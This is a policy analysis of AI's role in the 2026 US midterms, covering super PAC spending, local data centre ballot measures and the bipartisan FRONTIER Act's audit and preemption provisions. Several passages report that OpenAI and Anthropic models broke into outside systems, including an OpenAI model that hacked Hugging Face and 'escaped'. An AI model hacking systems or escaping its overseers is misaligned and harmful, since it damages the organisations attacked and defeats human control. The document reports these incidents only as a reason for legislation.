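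Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews also campaigned for stronger online protections for children and for phone-free schools (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote. Carson said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you".

One race is limited evidence for that conclusion. Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas, Texas, Iowa and Ohio, and AI groups spent under $300,000 in Kansas and Iowa combined. The result shows that $4.8 million was not enough to save a Republican in what had been a safe state, but not whether the money or the nickname lost her votes.

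### What voters told the exit polls

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. NBC also found that two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. Aidan Yao, an investment strategist quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

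The 56% figure is less impressive when compared with answers to similar questions. CBS News (2026) reported that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Respondents tend to call many issues important when they can choose any number. When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Trump's approval rating stood at 38%, and voters who thought the economy was bad mostly chose Democrats. These two facts are enough to explain a Democratic wave without considering AI.

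The broadcasters' polls may also not be independent of each other. CBS News disclosed that in 2025 it shared a single survey by the research company SSRS with ABC, the Associated Press, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If they did so again in 2026, the matching NBC and CBS results on data centres come from the same survey.

Data centres may still have helped Democrats at the margin. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a team of survey researchers, describes an August poll of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed a data centre in their community, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were more likely to intend to vote Democratic even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics.

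A single survey can't show whether opposition to data centres led people to vote Democratic, though. Democratic candidates had been campaigning against data centres for months, so some voters may have adopted the view of the party they already preferred. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a local data centre but voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development. He later announced a halt to data centre permits, but still lost to a Democrat who wanted a full moratorium.

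### Forty of 41 local votes

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Other counts of the total range from 33 to 44, because some trackers published before counting ended or used different definitions. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reported Ballotpedia's finding that 46 of the 47 measures decided in all of 2026 had gone against the industry.

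Voters in ten states approved local restrictions on data centres. Some headlines said the states had banned them, but many of the rules are narrower than a ban. A common type limits facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, and others suspend approvals for a fixed period, such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, bars for ten years any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

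Across the measures, 77% of voters chose restrictions, as did nearly 80% in Joliet, Illinois, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). A group that opposes data centres estimated that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the money evidently had little effect on people who knew what was planned nearby and could vote on it directly.

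More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, so they were on the ballot in places where opponents were already organised. A random sample of towns would probably have voted less lopsidedly. None of the measures requires anyone to test a model. When respondents to the August survey explained their views on data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry.

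### Deterrence, reaction or very little

Leading the Future's critics and some of its admirers agree that it wanted to frighten legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the network had hoped to intimidate legislators into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety". Election results are a poor test of whether it worked, since they don't show which bills legislators were too frightened to introduce, and nobody records those.

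The visible cases suggest that pro-AI spending does not deter politicians from backing regulation. Lasher, Wiener and Rutinel all won after backing state AI laws. So did Doug Fiefia, who won his Republican primary in Utah after denouncing AI super PACs. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. But these candidates had already taken a side, and spending would mainly deter politicians who had not.

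Leading the Future also has an easier task than its opponents. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network can therefore block a bill without persuading a majority, and its gifts to dozens of safe incumbents may buy enough access to weaken or delay one. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group, predicted before the election that the money would pay off once the new Congress met. Votes on bills would test his prediction much better than the midterms did.

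The case that money provoked a reaction rests heavily on Bores. Calvin credits the attacks with lifting him to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Bores did rise after Leading the Future named him, but $19 million of spending in his favour and months of national news coverage would help most candidates. The evidence of a reaction is better among organisers and donors. Public First formed to oppose Leading the Future, and Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of workers and activists, followed in June 2026 with the same purpose. Brockman and Conway stopped donating.

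The simplest explanation of the general election results is that AI money mattered little. Both networks had mostly withdrawn from contested races, Republicans backed by each network lost in the Democratic wave, and Lasher had been expected to win his primary from the start. The main reason for doubt is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance had spent heavily to remove. The Democratic wave can't explain his loss, though local factors might.

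The money may have affected the partisan divide over AI more than the result of any race. Both networks supported candidates of both parties, which should have helped keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, but the donors behind Leading the Future also gave elsewhere. Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving in this election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, most of it for Republicans. Democrats could therefore portray the industry as a Republican ally in their campaigns, and many did. After Conway left, Leading the Future had no named Democratic donor to point to in response.

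## After the elections: party lines and cross-party strategy

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027, but President Trump, who opposes new duties on AI developers, has two more years in office. Neither party will be able to pass a federal AI safety law alone. A House bill that began with three sponsors from each party has become the main test of whether they can pass one together.

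### What the White House accepts

After the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. On 13 September, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing the technology. Trump rejected calls for more guardrails the next day, arguing that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could benefit China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. He wrote in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

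Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

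The accord is less of a reversal than it looks. In 2025 Trump ended developers' duty to report to the government but kept voluntary testing, and in June 2026 he signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By then his administration had begun to take the dangers more seriously. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, especially in what senior officials said and did about AI's national security risks.

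The White House and its critics both want outside auditors, so they agree on more than Trump's post suggests. They disagree about whether the law should force companies to heed those auditors. Under the accord, a company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment, but under a statute it could face a fine or an order to stop using the model.

### What Democrats can do alone

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Committee majorities can normally hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the minority's consent. On election night, a social media user suggested televised trials of technology executives, and Democratic Senator Ed Markey replied that somebody would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

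Their plans cover much more than safety. Lau and colleagues list promised inquiries into data centres, surveillance, Elon Musk, the White House's ties to industry and the sale of advanced chips to China. AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is also on the agenda, and hearings could be useful there. OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to a letter from House members described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. A committee could find out why, but requiring companies to report future incidents would take a law.

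Democrats have also not settled who will lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee on AI. He kept his post as Democratic leader against a challenger who had backed one.

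Investigations could widen the partisan gap. If Democratic leaders blame safety failures mainly on Trump's closeness to the industry, Republican voters will hear about incident reporting from people they distrust, much as they heard about climate change. Hearings on what happened in a company's test environment would carry less of this risk than hearings on the president's donors, but the same committees may well hold both.

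Democrats may use their new power faster in the states. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. More state safety laws would probably strengthen developers' demand for a single federal rule, which would then have more state laws to override.

### Three versions of a federal bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, while letting them continue to regulate how people use them.

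Opponents of preemption immediately attacked that exchange. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. ARI had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. The head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, objected to restricting states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups also objected.

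The sponsors then divided the draft among several bills. Eleven of these cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

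- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it deploys the model, and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety plan and undergo an annual audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether its precautions are good enough.

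The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which President Biden's order did not allow. A provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge either in court.

By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach known as floor preemption. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

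### What happens to a stricter state law

Suppose a state required frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every three months, more often than any version of the federal bill requires. Under the June draft, the state could not enforce that law for three years. The federal audit and transparency duties would expire after the same period unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress did nothing, the state could begin enforcing its law just as the federal duties ended.

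The July bill covers fewer subjects. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. It would still block the quarterly audit, and the official summary gives no end date for the block. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, so the word "new" may not protect existing laws.

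| State rule | June draft | July bill | Reported November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of frontier developers every three months | Blocked for three years | Blocked, with no stated end date | Stands |
| Audit of frontier developers every two years | Blocked for three years | Blocked, with no stated end date | Overridden as weaker |
| Published summaries of training data | Blocked for three years | Apparently stands | Presumably stands |
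| Limits on chatbots for children | Stands | Stands | Presumably stands |

Under floor preemption, the state with the quarterly audit could effectively set the rule for the country. Republicans such as Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the sponsors, wanted a federal law partly to prevent this. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gave a stronger example of conflict at a December panel reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. Audit rules rarely conflict like this, because a company audited every three months also meets an annual requirement. The objection to a floor for frontier rules is therefore mostly about cost and who sets the rules.

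Supporters of a floor can point to how much the July bill would leave to the president's appointees. An official chosen by the Secretary of Commerce would license the verification organisations and write the minimum standards for safety plans. The official could also raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, as long as it still covered those whose work posed catastrophic risk. An administration that disliked the law could use this power to exempt some companies, and under a ceiling no state could fill the gap.

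State attorneys general could partly check an administration that did little to enforce the federal law, because they could sue developers under it themselves. However, under the verification section published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a later suit by the US Attorney General would put a state's case on hold where the two overlapped. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

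Trahan's revision answers most of the objections that safety groups and unions raised in June. ARI had already found the July version better than the draft but in need of "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). Yet the revision removes the single national standard that Republican sponsors had gained in the exchange. As a possible compromise, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested at the same panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and override a state law only where the two directly conflict. That would still leave stricter state audits in force, so it may not satisfy Obernolte.

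### Sixty votes and a veto

With 56 seats, Senate Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. A budget bill would avoid the filibuster, but a requirement to test AI models would be hard to fit within the rules for such a bill.

Trump could then veto whatever passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and no Democrat defected, the bill's supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, compared with the four Republican senators needed to bring the bill to a vote.

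Congress can still pass large bills with votes from both parties when the president wants them. According to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026), a nearly 500-page bill to speed up permits for energy projects passed the Senate by 62 to 33 in November and the House by 249 to 176 in early December, with 46 Democrats in favour. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had urged Democrats to hold out for a better deal once they controlled both chambers. Trahan faces a similar choice on AI, except that Trump had promised to sign the permitting bill.

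Congress also has little time left to pass the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, although Schruers thought Congress might do something narrower.

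### Republicans who support safety rules

Obernolte is an unusual sponsor for a bill that regulates industry. He studied AI in graduate school and made a fortune in video games. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) notes that he voted against certifying the 2020 presidential election and that Trump has endorsed him several times. He also signed the September letter, in which ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to advance AI safety bills. The House was about to recess until after the elections, and Johnson sent members home a day early.

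On 19 November two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It intends to develop and endorse bills, brief members after serious incidents and involve members who don't sit on the relevant committees (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). Seven of its 26 other founding members are Republicans, which Smalley considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

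The caucus's eight Republicans, out of 29 members, are a respectable start but far too few to override a veto. Even if all eight return in January and vote together, supporters would need about 23 more. Joining the caucus also doesn't commit a member to any particular bill. Zoe Lofgren, who led the congressional Democrats' letter against California's SB 1047 in 2024, is a member, as are the FRONTIER Act's two authors, who now disagree about its central compromise. Three of the eight Republicans represent Utah, where the White House opposed HB 286 earlier in the year.

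Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. He told the December panel that legislators were considering mandatory audits, but worried about enlarging government and about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress, and let states keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. This division of labour is closer to Obernolte's than one might expect from a leading opponent of preemption. Fiefia's quarrel is with overriding states before Congress has shown that it can keep up. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the federal proposal. (Keith attributes the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, although it comes from the June draft.)

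Trahan's version might win votes from Republicans who support state power. Several Republican senators helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, and one of them, Josh Hawley, is investigating the Hugging Face attack. These senators could accept floor preemption on states' rights grounds. But senators who defended their states' laws against federal interference may not want new federal duties either.

### The case for allies in both parties

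Some advocates fear that if AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans will block it while they can and repeal it when they return to power, so they want sponsors from both parties and arguments not tied to either. Moran says AI "should not be a partisan issue". Beyer, a Democrat, told MeriTalk that he would gladly support a Republican-led bill as long as it left out the kind of preemption then being proposed.

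The fear of repeal has some basis. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. Statutes are harder to remove, but a party-line vote can undo them too. Democrats passed the climate subsidies of 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut many of them back in the 2025 budget law, the same law from which senators had removed the AI moratorium. The main counterexample is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which survived a determined attempt at repeal in 2017 even though no Republican had voted for its final passage.

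The health law may have survived because millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance. People don't notice a catastrophe that a law prevents, so an AI safety law would have fewer voters ready to defend it. The climate subsidies complicate this explanation, because Congress cut them even though they benefited identifiable companies and workers, many in Republican districts. Concentrated benefits evidently protect a law only if the recipients can sway enough votes.

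The evidence that neutral language protects a bill is weaker. SB 1047 and HB 286 both left out equity provisions, and both failed. Neutral framing can remove one reason to vote no, but it does not lower the cost of an audit or resolve a president's objection to compulsory rules.

Sponsors of the July bill backed the same text but argued for it in different terms. In statements published in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for sparing small innovators from red tape, while Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Letting sponsors make their own cases may be a more practical way to hold a coalition together than agreeing on shared language, though it becomes harder when opponents quote each sponsor to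 the other's voters.

Cross-party bargaining can also produce a strong bill. The FRONTIER Act had Republican co-sponsors and contained compulsory audits and a power to suspend dangerous models. California's SB 53, which a Democratic governor signed in a state his party dominates, has neither provision. In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how likely states are to pass something stricter, and on whether a bill with such strong duties could have kept its Republican sponsors through a floor vote, which it never reached.

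### The case for one committed party

The opposing view is that mild support from both parties often produces letters, caucuses and little else. A party that makes an issue its own can give it committee time, trade other priorities for it and appoint officials who believe in it. Opponents of abortion won this way. In Leicht's view, AI safety had so far gained the enemies that come with being tied to a party, but none of these benefits.

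State legislation supports this view fairly well. Colorado Democrats passed the 2021 insurance law over Republican opposition, and Democratic governors signed the frontier safety laws in California and New York. None of these laws needed 60 votes in the U.S. Senate. Full control of six more state governments gives Democrats more places to pass similar laws, unless Congress first limits how strict state laws can be.

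Control of the agenda is the best argument for the one-party approach in Congress. The September letter's signatories came from both parties and had recent break-ins to cite, but they could not make Johnson schedule a vote. From January, a Democratic Speaker could schedule one, or attach safety duties to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. The duties would still need some Republican votes, but a president is less likely to veto a defence bill over one provision than to veto a separate AI bill.

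However, there is little sign that Democrats are committed enough to make such trades. The veto of SB 1047, the quarrel over committee jurisdictions and an oversight agenda dominated by other subjects all suggest that the party favours safety rules in principle but gives many other issues higher priority. Voters don't see AI as the Democrats' issue, either. In midterm polling cited by Smalley, 43% trusted neither party to manage it. If advocates allied themselves with Democrats now, they could turn the party's opponents against them without getting the party's full attention.

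The two approaches also suit different stages of legislation. One committed party can get a bill to the floor, but a federal statute needs Republican votes until the Senate's rules, its membership or the president changes. In states that one party controls, advocates can pass a bill without the other party and deal with the risk of repeal later. An organisation could sensibly work mainly with Democrats in New York and with Republicans in Utah, though its opponents would tell each party about its work with the other.

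### Concrete harms and extinction

Advocates also disagree over which danger to talk about. Some think that warnings of human extinction sound remote, attract ridicule and give listeners nothing to do, whereas talking about a named child or a hacked company makes people act. The legislative record so far mostly supports their view. Beyer regards the Take It Down Act as the exception to Congress's lack of progress on AI since the 2024 House task force. Ted Cruz, who led the campaign for the moratorium, introduced the act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. In Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, measures on chatbots outlasted duties on frontier developers.

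But parents and people who live near data centres can get what they want without anyone testing a frontier model. An advocate who relies on their anger may help pass a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk, and legislators may then consider AI dealt with.

The break-ins avoid this problem because they harmed real organisations and involved loss of control, the risk that frontier rules are meant to reduce. Houchin cited the OpenAI escape when she introduced the FRONTIER Act, and the new caucus gave the break-ins as a reason for forming. A few days before the September letter, industry insiders had warned that AI could end human life within a decade. The letter instead called for legislation in response to documented attacks, which it described as warning shots. Legislators from both parties could sign it without agreeing on the risk of extinction.

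Warnings of extinction may still be needed to explain why a rule should cover models that have not yet hurt anyone. A cyberattack justifies better monitoring of cyber tests, but it is a weaker argument for auditing whether models can help people make biological weapons. The July bill combines the two arguments by defining catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These thresholds exclude ordinary accidents but still describe an event that a legislator can imagine.

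If Fiefia's bill in 2027 again combines duties on chatbots with duties on frontier developers, the amendments will show which set of duties Utah's Republicans are willing to defend against the White House.
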